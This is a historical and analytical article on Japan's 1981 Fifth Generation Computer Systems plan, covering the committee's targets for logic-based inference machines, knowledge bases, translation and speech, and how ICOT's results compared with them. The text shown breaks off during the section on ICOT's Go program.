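# What Japan's Fifth Generation computer project promised in 1981

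## The committee, its report and the Tokyo conference

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese government programme to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge, at a time when computers mostly calculated with numbers. A committee under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, began work on the plan in 1979 and presented it at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The committee planned machines that would understand speech, translate, answer specialists' questions and draw as many as a billion logical conclusions a second, with prototypes due in 1990. A new research institute, ICOT, took up the work in 1982.

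The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body, set up the committee and published its findings. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981; "the Preliminary report") is the fullest statement of what the committee promised.

### Four generations and a fifth

Engineers counted computer generations by the component that did the switching. Yuji Yamadori, a director at JIPDEC, gave the usual list in a text that Kahaner (1993) reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second used transistors and diodes, and the third used integrated circuits, with several transistors on one chip. Large scale integration, which put thousands of transistors on a chip, counted as "third and a half". The fourth generation used very large scale integration (VLSI),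 which was only just arriving in 1981.

By that count, a fifth generation should have had a fifth type of component. The committee considered two candidates, superconducting switches called Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide chips, both more than ten times as fast as silicon. It left their development to another project and planned to use VLSI, because it thought the new devices would take too many years to mature. If one proved practical during the project, the project could still adopt it.

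The machine was to be new in how it worked and what it was for. Yamadori wrote that all earlier generations had followed the scheme of the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one after another. The committee wanted many processors working at once, with a step of reasoning as their basic operation.

I. Toda, an engineer at the telephone corporation NTT, placed this in a longer history during a panel discussion that JIPDEC (1982) printed in its *Jipdec Report* No. 49. Toda said that new components replace old ones, while computers keep their old functions as they gain new ones. In his account, the first computers only computed. Memory and stored programs came next, then communication with distant users, then a little perception, in the form of character and voice recognition. Inference was the next function to add. The "fifth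 generation" label was loose enough that another panelist, N. Szyperski of the West German research society GMD, called it "a very good marketing idea".

### Facts, rules and conclusions

An inference here is one step of a syllogism, which derives a conclusion from facts and rules. For example, it takes one inference to conclude that a whale breathes air from the fact that a whale is a mammal and the rule that every mammal breathes air. The committee used this measure when it set speed targets for its machines.

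A knowledge base stores such facts and rules so that a program can search them and reason from them. The committee planned three kinds. The first, a general one, would hold something like common sense, along with everyday words, sentence patterns and dictionaries, mainly so that the machine could understand language. The second would describe the computer system itself, including the specifications of its processors. The third would hold specialist knowledge for particular fields, such as chip design.

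Logic programming is a way of writing programs as facts and rules. In Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, the whale example takes two lines:

`mammal(whale).`

`breathes_air(X) :- mammal(X).`

The second line reads "X breathes air if X is a mammal". To ask whether whales breathe air, a user types `breathes_air(whale)`. The machine searches for a rule that could prove this and finds the second line, which requires that a whale be a mammal. It then finds that fact in its store and answers yes. If the program also had a rule that every bird breathes air, and the machine tried that rule first, it would find no fact saying that a whale is a bird, so it would go back and try the mammal rule.

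The committee described this as "trial-and-error" inference and contrasted it with the procedural languages of the day, in which the programmer specifies the steps in order. It chose Prolog as the starting point for the project's own core language. Logic programming also seemed to suit parallel hardware, since different processors could try different rules at the same time. The committee especially hoped for data flow machines, parallel computers in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

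In the committee's sketch, an inference machine replaced the central processor, a knowledge base machine replaced main memory and the filing system, and an "intelligent interface" for speech, pictures and ordinary language replaced the input and output channels. Computers of every size, from personal machines upwards, would have all three parts and share one programming language.

The practical gain was supposed to be that the computer would take over modelling and programming from its user. With existing computers, a person had to describe a problem, model it and turn the model into a program. A fifth-generation machine would need only the description. The committee called all this knowledge information processing.

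### Who made the promises

In the mid-1970s the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked JIPDEC to look into a computer that would break with existing theory and technology. JIPDEC was founded in 1967 and had the support of government and industry. Profits from bicycle racing, passed through a fund for the machine industry, helped pay for its publications, including the Preliminary report. MITI's Electronics Policy Division organized the new committee, and JIPDEC served as its secretariat.

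Accounts differ slightly on how long the study took. The preface to JIPDEC's Preliminary report describes a two-year investigation beginning in 1979, while Yamadori wrote of three years. Koichi Furukawa, who sat on the committee's task group, gave dates that fit both. In the account that Kahaner reprinted, he wrote that the committee settled the project's objectives by the end of 1980 and then spent 1981 on technical questions, social impact and the shape of the project. He counted well over a hundred meetings and about as many participants.

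The main committee had 22 members in 1980. Six were university professors, from Tokyo, Keio, Kyoto and Waseda. Two came from the ElectroTechnical Laboratory, a state research institute. Seven worked for electronics companies: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Nippon Electric (NEC), Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric, Oki and a Matsushita subsidiary. Two, from a bank and a shipbuilder, represented computer users, and the remaining five came from NTT, JIPDEC and similar bodies. There was also a task group of ten, five of them from the ElectroTechnical Laboratory.

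Three sub-committees did the detailed work, and their make-up differed a good deal:

- Hajime Karatsu, managing director of the Matsushita subsidiary, chaired the one on "systematization technology", the committee's term for turning chips, machine designs and programs into complete working systems. The bank and the shipbuilder had seats here.
- Kazuhiro Fuchi, head of information sciences at the ElectroTechnical Laboratory, chaired basic theory. Its members came from universities, Fuchi's own laboratory and NTT, and no computer manufacturer had a seat.
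- Hideo Aiso, a professor at Keio University, chaired computer architecture, where engineers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC sat beside academics.

The manufacturers therefore had much more say in the design of the machines than in the theory behind them, including the commitment to logic, which was the most unusual part of the plan.

### Why Japan wanted such a machine

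The committee considered society's needs before turning to the computers. It expected fifth-generation machines to be in wide use in the 1990s and named four needs they should meet.

The first was low productivity outside the factories. Computer control had transformed manufacturing, but farming, fishing, distribution, public services and office work had hardly changed. The committee wanted systems for these areas that could handle documents, pictures and speech, and process Japanese in a natural way. It thought farming and fishing might become industries efficient enough to make Japan fully self-sufficient in food.

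International competition and cooperation came second. Japan produced about 15% of its energy and about 0.3% of its oil, by the committee's figures, but it had a well-educated, hard-working labour force. The committee proposed treating information as a resource on a par with food and energy, and building industries on it. Translation systems would ease dealings with other countries, and intelligent robots and design tools would keep Japanese firms competitive.

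The third need was to save energy and resources. Computers could cut consumption directly, simulate new sources of energy, make products last longer by detecting damage early, and reduce how much people had to travel.

The last was an ageing society. The committee expected people of 65 or over to make up 12% of the population in 1990, with rising medical and welfare costs and relatively fewer workers to meet them. It suggested better medical information systems, aids for disabled people, computer-based teaching for older people and systems that let people work from home. It also warned that rulers should not be able to use computers as a tool for governing people.

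The committee gave these four needs as reasons for the project but set measurable goals only for the machines. An aim such as "increase productivity in low-productivity areas" cannot be checked the way a target vocabulary size can.

The four needs reflected a wish to change Japan's place in the world. The committee wrote that the country had mostly followed others in computing and should now stop "playing 'catch-up'" and set goals of leadership and creativity. It said a lead in this field would help the domestic computer industry, give Japan bargaining power and fulfil its duty as an economic power to contribute something new. At the conference, S. Okamatsu, who directed electronics policy at MITI, said that government policy had so far meant developing technologies after other countries had announced them, and called this project "a complete departure from the past".

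### Four days in October

The International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems ran from 19 to 22 October 1981 in Tokyo, in the hall of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. It opened on a Monday afternoon with an address by the Minister of International Trade and Industry. Moto-oka then had fifty minutes for the keynote, "Challenge for Knowledge Information Processing Systems". The three sub-committee chairmen followed with overview talks: Karatsu on social needs, Fuchi on knowledge information processing and Aiso on architecture.

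Over the next two days, eight 45-minute talks set out the Japanese research plans. The four on Tuesday covered inference, knowledge bases, the interface between people and machines, and a personal computer built specially for logic programming. The four on Wednesday covered hardware, with new architectures for inference and for knowledge bases, VLSI design, and early research on data flow and database machines. All eight speakers had taken part in the sub-committees. Five of them worked at the ElectroTechnical Laboratory, and none came from a manufacturer.

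The organizers also invited six speakers from abroad. The best known was Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow field.

| Speaker | Institution | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Feigenbaum | Stanford University | Innovation in symbol manipulation |
| Wolfgang Bibel | Technical University of Munich | Logic program synthesis |
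| Gilles Kahn | INRIA, France | The scope of symbolic computation |
| Bruce McCormick | University of Illinois | A cognitive architecture for computer vision |
| Philip Treleaven | University of Newcastle upon Tyne | Analysis of fifth-generation architecture |
| Jonathan Allen | MIT | Algorithms, architecture and technology |

The conference also included panel discussions on knowledge information processing and architecture, and closed with a third on the likely impact of the new machines.

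### Three versions of the plan

The committee's plan reached English readers in three forms, which are easy to confuse because two share a title and all three share some wording.

The Preliminary report of autumn 1981 runs to 89 pages. Its first three chapters summarize the plan and explain the background, the social needs and the expected effects. The fourth takes up about two thirds of the report and sets out 26 research themes in seven groups. Many themes have an interim and a final target, and a schedule near the end repeats some of these targets.

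The second version is the keynote printed in the conference proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, which Moto-oka edited and North-Holland published in 1982. It is subtitled "Preliminary Report on Fifth Generation Computer Systems", is credited to Moto-oka and others, and fills about ninety pages, far too many to read aloud in fifty minutes. Its length and subtitle suggest that it is the committee's report again, perhaps with small changes. The committee's most famous number, at least, seems to have stayed the same. Furukawa's account of the proposals, published in March 1993 as the project was closing, gives the same range of 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second as the 1981 report.

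The third and much shorter version is a "summary" of the Preliminary report, which JIPDEC published in its Report No. 49 in March 1982 along with the minutes of the closing panel. The summary reproduces only the first three sections of the opening chapter, on background, required functions and the general picture of the system. It ends just before the section that names 1990 as the target year for prototypes. It includes nothing from the fourth chapter, and gives no reasoning speed or vocabulary size. Its only statements on timing are the hope that a new kind of system would appear "in about ten years" and the expectation that fifth-generation machines would be in wide use in the 1990s.

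## Targets for reasoning speed, stored knowledge and chips

### Three parts and one language

In JIPDEC's published report, the committee followed a question through the three parts of its planned machine: inference, knowledge base and intelligent interface. Suppose someone who has been talking about whales asks aloud, "Do they breathe air?" The interface uses its knowledge of the language to analyse the sentence's structure, then analyses its meaning in the light of the conversation so far, so that "they" becomes "whales". The result may still have gaps, because people leave out what seems obvious. The inference part fills these from the knowledge base, searches for an answer and stores anything new it works out. It then removes anything self-evident from the answer, and the interface turns the rest into speech or text.

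A general-purpose machine would have the three parts in roughly equal proportion. The committee also wanted versions in which one part was stronger, such as a computer with extra inference power for expert advice or one with extra storage for very large bodies of knowledge. Local networks would connect the different kinds of machine.

In Furukawa's summary of the proposals, which Kahaner reprinted, the machines' common logic programming language was the boundary between hardware and software. It would replace machine code. Engineers would build processors to run it, and programmers would write everything else on top of it.

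The knowledge base could use the same language. In *Research and development on knowledge base systems at ICOT* (1986), Itoh pointed out that logic can represent the tables of an ordinary database, since each row is a fact, and that rules can extend them. In Itoh's example, the database lists only fathers and mothers, but a user can ask for someone's ancestors because a rule defines an ancestor as a parent or an ancestor of a parent. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logic programming as the means of combining this kind of knowledge processing with parallel processing.

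Prolog was poorly suited to parallel hardware. Furukawa wrote that it lacked concurrency, a way to express several activities at once, and ICOT's researchers designed a new language, KL1, to replace it. KL1 programs also consist of logical rules, but once the machine commits to a rule, it does not go back to try another. This made it easier to spread a program over many processors, but removed the automatic trial and error that the committee had wanted from Prolog.

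### Was slow hardware the main obstacle?

The committee thought artificial intelligence was close to understanding ordinary language but had not got past small vocabularies and narrow subjects. It gave three reasons. Researchers tended to lose interest once they had solved a problem in principle. Computers designed for arithmetic had almost no functions for inference, so programs ran too slowly for large experiments. Preparing the data and programs also took a lot of work. The committee considered weak computer performance the most harmful of the three, and concluded that researchers should get a machine suited to artificial intelligence early in the project.

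The committee offered no evidence for that ranking, and one of its own examples suggests the opposite. It wrote that researchers had once thought machine translation was within easy reach. Work on it had declined because it proved too difficult, according to the committee, which did not blame slow computers.

Itoh's paper, written four years into the project, also suggests that speed was only part of the problem. ICOT still had to decide what counts as knowledge, how to represent it, how to get it out of experts, and how to keep new knowledge consistent with old. Faster processors would let researchers test their answers to these questions sooner, but researchers would still have to come up with the answers. Itoh thought that builders of small expert systems had answered such questions to some extent, but that a large, shared knowledge base was often a different kind of problem.

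### What a LIPS measured

The committee measured reasoning speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). It assumed that an existing computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for each inference, and estimated that the computers of 1981 reached about 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. Elsewhere in the report, it assumed that a general-purpose computer ran 4 million instructions a second, which is equivalent to 4,000 to 40,000 LIPS. The estimate for existing computers was therefore, if anything, slightly too high.

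The final target was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The machines of 1981 ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, so meeting the target required a speedup of between 1,000 and 100,000 times, depending on which machine and which end of the target range were compared.

The committee also set smaller steps for its logic programming machines:

- 0.1 million LIPS for a machine that ran logic programs through firmware, low-level code built into a fairly conventional processor.
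- 0.1 to 1 million LIPS for a personal machine.
- 50–60 million to 1 billion LIPS for a parallel machine.

The firmware machine would therefore only have matched the best computers of 1981. The parallel range started at about half the minimum of the headline target, so a machine could have met the parallel target but missed the headline one.

The committee wanted the data flow machine to be the basis for high-speed processing. The interim target was a version with 100 processors that ran 50 million instructions a second. The final target was 1,000 to 10,000 processors and 1 billion to 10 billion instructions a second.

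These figures are hard to reconcile with the LIPS target. The committee did not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from the committee's numbers. At 100 instructions per inference, 100 million LIPS takes 10 billion instructions a second, and at 1,000 per inference, 1 billion LIPS takes 1 trillion. The final data flow machine would therefore reach the bottom of the LIPS target only if it ran at its top speed and used the fewest instructions per inference. In the worst case it would manage 1 million LIPS, a hundredth of the minimum.

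The figure of 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference applied to existing computers, and hardware designed for logic might need far fewer. At 10 instructions per inference, the data flow machine's top speed would give the full billion inferences per second.

### How fast ICOT's machines ran

ICOT's final machines, five models called Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs), did cut the number of instructions sharply. Each processor ran its own stream of instructions, much as ordinary processors do, so the PIMs were not data flow computers. They had special instructions for operations that logic programs use constantly, and they labelled each piece of data with its type, which saves the work of checking it.

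In *What is PIM?*, a description prepared for its 1992 demonstrations, ICOT reported that a processor in either of the two main models, PIM/p and PIM/m, performed 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second. A reduction corresponds roughly to one inference. It replaces a goal with the conditions of a matching rule, for example replacing "a whale breathes air" with "a whale is a mammal". From the speed of one processor, ICOT calculated a total of about 250 million reductions a second for a full PIM/p with 512 processors, and equated this with 3.6 billion instructions a second.

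The machine used about 14 instructions per reduction. Under the committee's old conversion, 3.6 billion instructions a second would have counted as only 3.6 to 36 million LIPS. The machine reached the target range because each reduction took far fewer instructions than the committee had assumed.

The figure came from a favourable test, "append", a tiny program that joins two lists by applying the same short rule repeatedly. Multiplying one processor's speed by 512 also leaves out the time that processors in a real parallel program lose exchanging messages or waiting for work. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, later measured ICOT's systems with several small programs and found that one called "life" gave quite different results from append.

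Two outside evaluators nevertheless accepted that ICOT had met the lower target. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, credited it with a machine that ran at 100 million LIPS. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, gave the same speed and thought it more than met the original target, but added that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". One likely difference is that a KL1 program never has to back out of a rule, so the machine does less bookkeeping at each step than it would when running Prolog.

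A forecast Furukawa made in 1993 implies a similar speed. It put a future circuit board at 20 million LIPS, 100 times as fast as PIM's single-processor board. That implies about 200,000 LIPS for each PIM board and roughly 100 million for 512 processors. The project therefore seems to have reached the bottom of the target range by 1992, on simple programs. It had not reached the top, 1 billion LIPS, which Furukawa expected a large cabinet of 500 to 1,000 processors could reach around the year 2000.

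In 1990, the year the committee had named for its prototypes, ICOT was much further from the minimum target. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, had reported a plan for a machine with 64 processors and 2 million LIPS by March 1989. ICOT built a parallel machine of this type, Multi-PSI, in the middle stage of the project. Furukawa estimated that each PIM processor was about two and a half times as fast as a Multi-PSI processor. If Multi-PSI had the planned 64 processors, it would have reached roughly 8 to 15 million LIPS on the append test, at most about a sixth of the minimum target.

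Furukawa's summary also gives a target of a thousand processors for the prototype. According to *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, ICOT had about 1,000 "in total", meaning across all five PIM models. The maximum sizes in *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* are 512 processors for PIM/p, 256 each for PIM/m and PIM/c, and 16 each for the two smallest models. These add up to 1,056, but no single model had more than 512.

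The evaluators were less sure that the special hardware had been worth building. Stickel agreed that it ran KL1 faster than standard processors, but thought such machines had little commercial future because their makers had to recover development costs from a small market, while sales of ordinary processors paid for constant improvement. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, expected the software to be the lasting legacy and asked of the PIMs, "Did you really need to build five?" Clark noted that a comparison with standard hardware might prove the need for specialized machines, but that ICOT had yet to make one.

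The new speed also allows a partial test of the committee's belief that slow computers were the main obstacle. If the committee was right, a gain of 1,000 times or more should have produced many useful applications. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire had hoped to see some of the technology in actual use by the end, but found few real-world applications despite the effort put into demonstrations. The test is not quite fair, since the fastest machines arrived only as the project was ending. However, according to *Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's programmers had already been developing parallel software with the system's operating system for more than four years.

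ICOT researchers Nitta and Wong came to a narrower view of what speed could do. In *The Role of Massive Parallelism in Parallel Inference Applications*, they found that large numbers of processors helped with heavy computation such as pattern matching and brute-force search, but they thought logical inference should still control how the problem as a whole was solved.

Later progress in speech recognition and translation did depend on vastly faster computers, which partly supports the committee's view. But those computers learned statistical patterns from large collections of speech and text instead of applying rules written by people. Without that change of method, faster computers would probably not have been enough.

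### Rules, data and retrieval

The committee set targets for stored knowledge in rules and data items, and allowed about 1,000 bytes for each item. The interim target of 1 million items comes to about 1 gigabyte (GB), and the final target of 100 million items to about 100 GB. The system was to find the knowledge it needed for an inference within several seconds.

Two related machines would handle the underlying data processing. The database machine would store and search large collections of data. The relational algebra machine would filter and combine tables, for example by matching a list of patients with a list of prescriptions.

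| Machine | Interim or experimental version | Final or practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base machine | 2,000 rules, 1 million items | 20,000 rules, 100 million items (100 GB) |
| Database machine | Up to 100 GB, 1,000 transactions a second | Up to 1,000 GB, 10,000 transactions a second |
| Relational algebra machine | No more than 100 processors | At least 500–600 processors |

Data would grow a hundredfold between the two stages, but rules only tenfold. The difference seems realistic, because an organization may already have millions of records, while someone has to work out each rule and check that it does not contradict the others. The committee wanted the interim system to be able to remove inconsistencies, and the final one to learn by generalizing from examples.

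ICOT's first attempt at the hardware was a database machine called Delta, which it built between 1982 and 1984. Delta had four special processors for sorting and combining data, each able to handle about 3 million bytes a second. At that rate, one processor would need more than nine hours to go through 100 GB. To answer within seconds, a system of the final size would have to search only a small part of its data. Itoh also reported that Delta and the inference machine exchanged so many commands and replies over a narrow connection that overall performance suffered.

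ICOT then put more of the work into software. By 1986 it was developing Kappa, a program that ran on its personal inference machine and searched a thesaurus of about a million words and a dictionary of about half a million. The thesaurus had about as many entries as the interim target, but this does not show that ICOT had met the target, because a word in a thesaurus is not a rule and may take up much less than 1,000 bytes.

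There is even less evidence for the final target. *International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992) lists Kappa-P, a parallel version of the database program, and Quixote, a language for representing knowledge, but no separate knowledge base machine. It gives no number of rules or storage capacity. The PIMs had plenty of working memory for their time. From ICOT's specifications, a full PIM/p would have had about 16 GB and a full PIM/m about 20 GB, more than the 1 to 10 GB that the committee had wanted for its data flow machine. These figures don't show whether ICOT ever filled a knowledge base with 20,000 rules or searched 100 GB in seconds.

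### Chips and numerical computing

The committee had excluded faster non-silicon devices, which made its speed targets harder to reach. The gains would have to come from putting more silicon transistors on each chip and more processors in each machine. The committee acknowledged that building a parallel system is much more difficult than using a faster switch, which tends to speed up the whole computer directly.

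The committee also planned a machine for scientific calculation, such as simulations that would replace experiments. It wanted this machine's processors to use "new high-speed devices", a partial exception to the exclusion. Each processor would perform 40 to 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) a second. The committee also planned a parallel system of 1,000 slower processors, each performing about 4 million operations a second, with an overall speed of about 1 billion. Their combined speed could in theory reach 4 billion, so the committee seems to have allowed for losing three quarters of it to coordination and waiting.

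For chips, the interim target was a complete computer design on a single chip of 1 million transistors, and the final target was one on a chip of 10 million. The committee expected chips of the larger size to be available around 1990 anyway, so it was mainly promising to use them rather than develop them. It also wanted design software that would let someone get a custom chip of a million transistors within three months.

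Commercial manufacturers passed the interim figure before 1990. Intel's 80486 processor, released in 1989, had about 1.2 million transistors. ICOT's chips had fewer, with 384,000 in the PIM/m processor chip, and no processor on the market in 1992 came near 10 million. ICOT also made less use of fully custom chips than the committee had hoped. Of the five PIM models, only the experimental PIM/k had them. The engineers of the other four built their processors from standard building blocks.

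## Targets for conversation, translation and other tasks

In its report, JIPDEC's committee expected that "anyone will be able to converse with computers", in everyday language and without special training. The computer would understand what people meant and give suitable answers. Machines would adapt to their users instead of requiring users to adapt, as they always had.

The committee's specification for the language part of the intelligent interface was much narrower:

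- The vocabulary would cover computing and one other branch of science or technology, including both specialist terms and common words.
- The system would adapt to its speakers and also communicate with "unspecified speakers", people whose voices it had not been prepared for.
- It would speak Japanese and English.
- It would recognize speech almost in real time.

A system that could discuss computers and chemistry would have met this specification even if it could not discuss train times or a sick child. The committee also left open whether the machine had to understand spoken English or only produce it. In another chapter, the committee wrote that people would communicate with the machine "with a certain extent of freedom", which is closer to the specification than to the general promise.

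The interface would handle pictures too, up to the complexity of medical photographs and drawings of fairly small machines. The interim target was pictures 70% as complex, but the committee gave no way to measure complexity.

### Interim and final targets

The committee set separate targets for particular tasks:

| Task | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5,000 words, as an aid to translators | 100,000 words, several languages, 90% accuracy, at 30% or less of the human cost |
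| Question answering | 2,000 Japanese words, 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Speech typewriter | Simple sentences, several hundred to several thousand words | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors |
| Spoken replies | Several thousand words | About 10,000 words, in natural conversation |
| Speaker identification | 50–60 people | Several hundred people |
| Picture retrieval | 10,000 items, at about half the final speed | 100,000 items, each found in 100 milliseconds on average |
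| Algebra | The abilities of an existing program, MACSYMA, plus inequalities and simple equations | "Sophisticated" handling of formulas, combined with stored knowledge |
| Go | "Subgrade 10" | "Grade 1" |
| Writing programs | Programs for particular fields | Large programs, such as database systems and language processors |

The speech typewriter would turn dictation into text, and the spoken-reply system would handle enquiries such as those made by telephone. None of the speech targets includes an error rate, so a typewriter with a 10,000-word vocabulary that got one word in five wrong could arguably have met its target, although the committee did want the resulting sentences to be comprehensible.

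The question-answering systems were meant for specialist fields. At the interim stage, users would have to supply extra information whenever a question was ambiguous. The final vocabulary could be as small as 5,000 words, half that of the speech systems, so the machine might correctly recognize a spoken word that was not in its question-answering vocabulary.

The committee planned a special query language for pictures but did not specify what kinds of requests the system had to answer. Fetching a drawing by its catalogue number is much easier than finding every drawing that contains a gear.

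Some of the algebra targets were easier to test than others. Researchers could have tested a new program against MACSYMA, an MIT program that could already manipulate formulas, but the final target included no comparable standard.

Go had the clearest scale. In this board game, weaker amateurs hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu, and stronger ones hold dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan. "Subgrade 10" and "grade 1" almost certainly mean 10 kyu and 1 dan. The committee did not give the Japanese terms, but its two different words match Go's two series of ranks. (If "grade 1" meant 1 kyu, the target would be one rank lower.) One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player puts on the board at the start, so the final program would have been about ten stones stronger than the interim one.

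The target for writing programs was probably the most ambitious, because the user would supply only a description in ordinary language. The computer would take suitable parts from a store of existing programs, combine them by inference and check that the result met the requirement. The committee thought computers could not yet rewrite existing software for a new type of machine entirely by themselves, but could greatly reduce the work people had to do.

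### What 90% accuracy could mean

The committee wanted translations to be 90% accurate, with people editing the remaining 10%. It did not say what the 90% was a percentage of, though the meaning of the target depends heavily on this.

Suppose the system translates a document of 1,000 sentences, each 20 words long. If 90% of the sentences are right, an editor has to repair 100. If instead 90% of the words are right and the errors are independent, each sentence has only about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of being entirely right, and the editor has to repair about 880. In practice errors tend to cluster, because one misread verb can spoil a whole clause, so the number would probably be lower.

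The committee may also have meant that the machine would translate 90% of a text and leave the rest to people, which would require it to detect the passages it could not handle. The committee did not name the languages or the kind of text either, and a weather report is far easier to translate than a contract.

The cost target helps a little. The English wording, "30% or less than" the cost of human translation, could mean a saving of 30% but more naturally means a ceiling of 30%. Suppose computer time is free and 100 of the 1,000 sentences are so bad that the editor has to translate them again. Retranslating them uses up 10% of the original human cost and leaves 20% for finding them. To find them, the editor would have to read all 1,000 sentences and check each one in a fifth of the time it takes to translate it. With 880 faulty sentences, the editor could not meet the target unless most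 of the repairs were very quick.

This calculation leaves out savings on other work, such as typing and layout. Those savings might have counted towards the 30%, because the committee wanted one system to handle everything from preparing the text to printing the translation.

### What ICOT left to others

ICOT did not try to build everything in the table. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told the magazine Creative Computing (1984) that its language research was mainly about meaning, "although we are also working on translation between Japanese and English". In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), he wrote that the project "does not directly include machine translation". He now saw ICOT's role as supplying technology for future translation systems to use.

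Fuchi argued that translating and answering questions are much the same problem. A translation system uses a knowledge base to analyse a sentence in one language, then generates a sentence in another. The same design can describe a question-answering system if the first sentence is a question and the second is its answer. Both kinds of system also face the problems of representing and acquiring knowledge that Itoh had described. This was a reasonable case for doing the basic research first, but it meant that ICOT would not test the committee's figures for accuracy and cost.

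Other organizations were already working on translation. Nagao, who had sat on the committee as a Kyoto University professor, described a separate government project that began in April 1982 (Nagao 1984). The Japan Information Center of Science and Technology compiled dictionaries of technical terms, while Kyoto University and the ElectroTechnical Laboratory worked on grammar, verb dictionaries and software. The resulting system translated abstracts of scientific papers. According to Nagao (1989), it showed that such a system could be practical and prompted companies to develop commercial ones.

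The Government of Canada (1984) counted about six new translation products on the Japanese market within roughly six months. It credited ICOT's research, but this seems doubtful because ICOT was only two years old and Nagao gave a different explanation.

MITI also entrusted a multilingual translation system to another body, CICC. According to Funaki (1993), this work began in 1987 and covered Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Indonesian and Malaysian. The researchers translated through an interlingua, a language-neutral representation of meaning. Direct translation among five languages requires 20 one-way systems, whereas an interlingua requires only five programs to analyse sentences and five to generate them.

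Fuchi wrote that researchers had conceived a large electronic dictionary within the Fifth Generation project, but that it had become a separate national project with its own institute.

ICOT appears to have done little on speech and pictures. Neither appears in the list of research fields in Furukawa's overview, which Kahaner reprinted, or among the seven parallel applications that Nitta and Wong listed. Gaines wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing* that ICOT had concentrated on machine architecture, with "no direct research on artificial intelligence or human-computer interaction". The quoted claim goes too far, because ICOT did study how computers could understand written language.

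The speech targets also looked difficult to other Japanese experts. In 1985 a government advisory council, whose proposals Gaines summarized, found that existing recognizers worked only with restricted speakers and vocabularies. It thought that handling the differences between voices, which the committee's "unspecified speakers" requirement called for, would take a breakthrough. After the project ended, the evaluator Philip Treleaven accepted in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that some of the project's estimates for speech had been over-ambitious, but he defended its wider influence on research.

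### Language and law at ICOT

ICOT made good use of logic programming in its work on written language. A grammar rule such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase" translates almost directly into a line of Prolog. Prolog can then work out a sentence's structure through its ordinary search for an answer, so researchers do not need to write a separate program.

Fuchi compared two methods of analysing sentences on the same model of computer. The older method, BUP, followed one possible analysis at a time, while the newer one, SAX, developed several side by side. On a 21-word English sentence, BUP took 112.5 seconds and SAX took 1.75. Across three sentences, SAX was between 30 and 64 times as fast. The two programs used different programming languages and compilers, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Even so, ICOT gained a great deal of speed here from better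 software, although the committee had named slow computers as the main obstacle to artificial intelligence.

The gain mattered for conversation, where almost two minutes is too long to wait for a machine to analyse one sentence. But the test covered only grammar, and the programs found five possible structures for the 21-word sentence. A computer has to use meaning and context to choose among them.

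ICOT's main attempt at that was DUALS, a program for understanding connected text. It drew on situation semantics, a theory that explains a sentence's meaning partly by the situation in which someone uses it. Furukawa listed DUALS among the project's results but gave no vocabulary size or success rate, so the program is hard to compare with the committee's targets.

HELIC-II, a legal reasoning program that ICOT demonstrated in 1992, was probably the nearest thing to the planned specialist adviser. Nitta and Wong explained that statutes often contain terms whose exact meaning depends on the facts. HELIC-II therefore had two parts. One searched old cases for similar facts and used them to suggest which legal terms applied to the new case. The other applied the statute's rules and produced a conclusion with the steps that led to it.

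HELIC-II solved several problems from the Penal Code. One stage of its search through old cases ran more than 50 times as fast on 64 processors as on a single processor. However, it represented a case as a network of events, objects and relations, and gave its conclusion as a tree of inferences, so a lay person could not describe a dispute in everyday Japanese and get advice. Nitta and Wong mentioned a collection of 50 old cases but gave no count of rules to compare with the target of 10,000.

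### Algebra and writing programs

For algebra, ICOT developed a programming language called CAL, which could solve sets of non-linear equations. It rewrites the equations as an equivalent set that is easier to solve. For example, given x + y = 5 and xy = 6, it can eliminate x to get y² − 5y + 6 = 0, so y is 2 or 3. This was progress towards a system that could solve problems with formulas, but Furukawa did not compare CAL with MACSYMA, so we can't tell from his overview whether ICOT met even the interim target.

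ICOT's best result on writing programs concerned compilers, which translate programs into a form that a machine can run efficiently. Its researchers used partial evaluation, which fixes some of a program's inputs in advance and simplifies what remains. An interpreter takes a program and some data, and runs the program on the data. If that program is fixed in advance, partial evaluation can produce a faster version that needs only the data. According to Furukawa, ICOT could obtain a compiler for a new language by describing an interpreter for it and applying this technique.

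The committee wanted computers to write "language processors", which include compilers. ICOT automated a useful step in programming, but someone still had to write the interpreter, which is already a precise and detailed program. The committee had hoped to start from a description of what the user needed.

### How strong was ICOT's Go program?

ICOT did develop a program to play Go, called GOG, but it could not rely on searching through future moves as chess programs did. Nitta and Wong put the number of possible moves at about 150 per turn in Go and 30 in chess. By those figures, looking seven moves ahead in Go means examining about 78,000 times as many sequences as in chess. ICOT's *Go Playing Game System "GOG" (The Parallel Version)* called a search of the full board "hopeless".

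GOG imitated a human player instead. It grouped the stones on the board into larger units and estimated the strength and territory of each. It then used twelve kinds of Go knowledge, such as capture, escape and invasion, to propose moves and give them points, and played the move with the highest total. In the parallel version, spare processors could also work on less urgent problems while the opponent was thinking.

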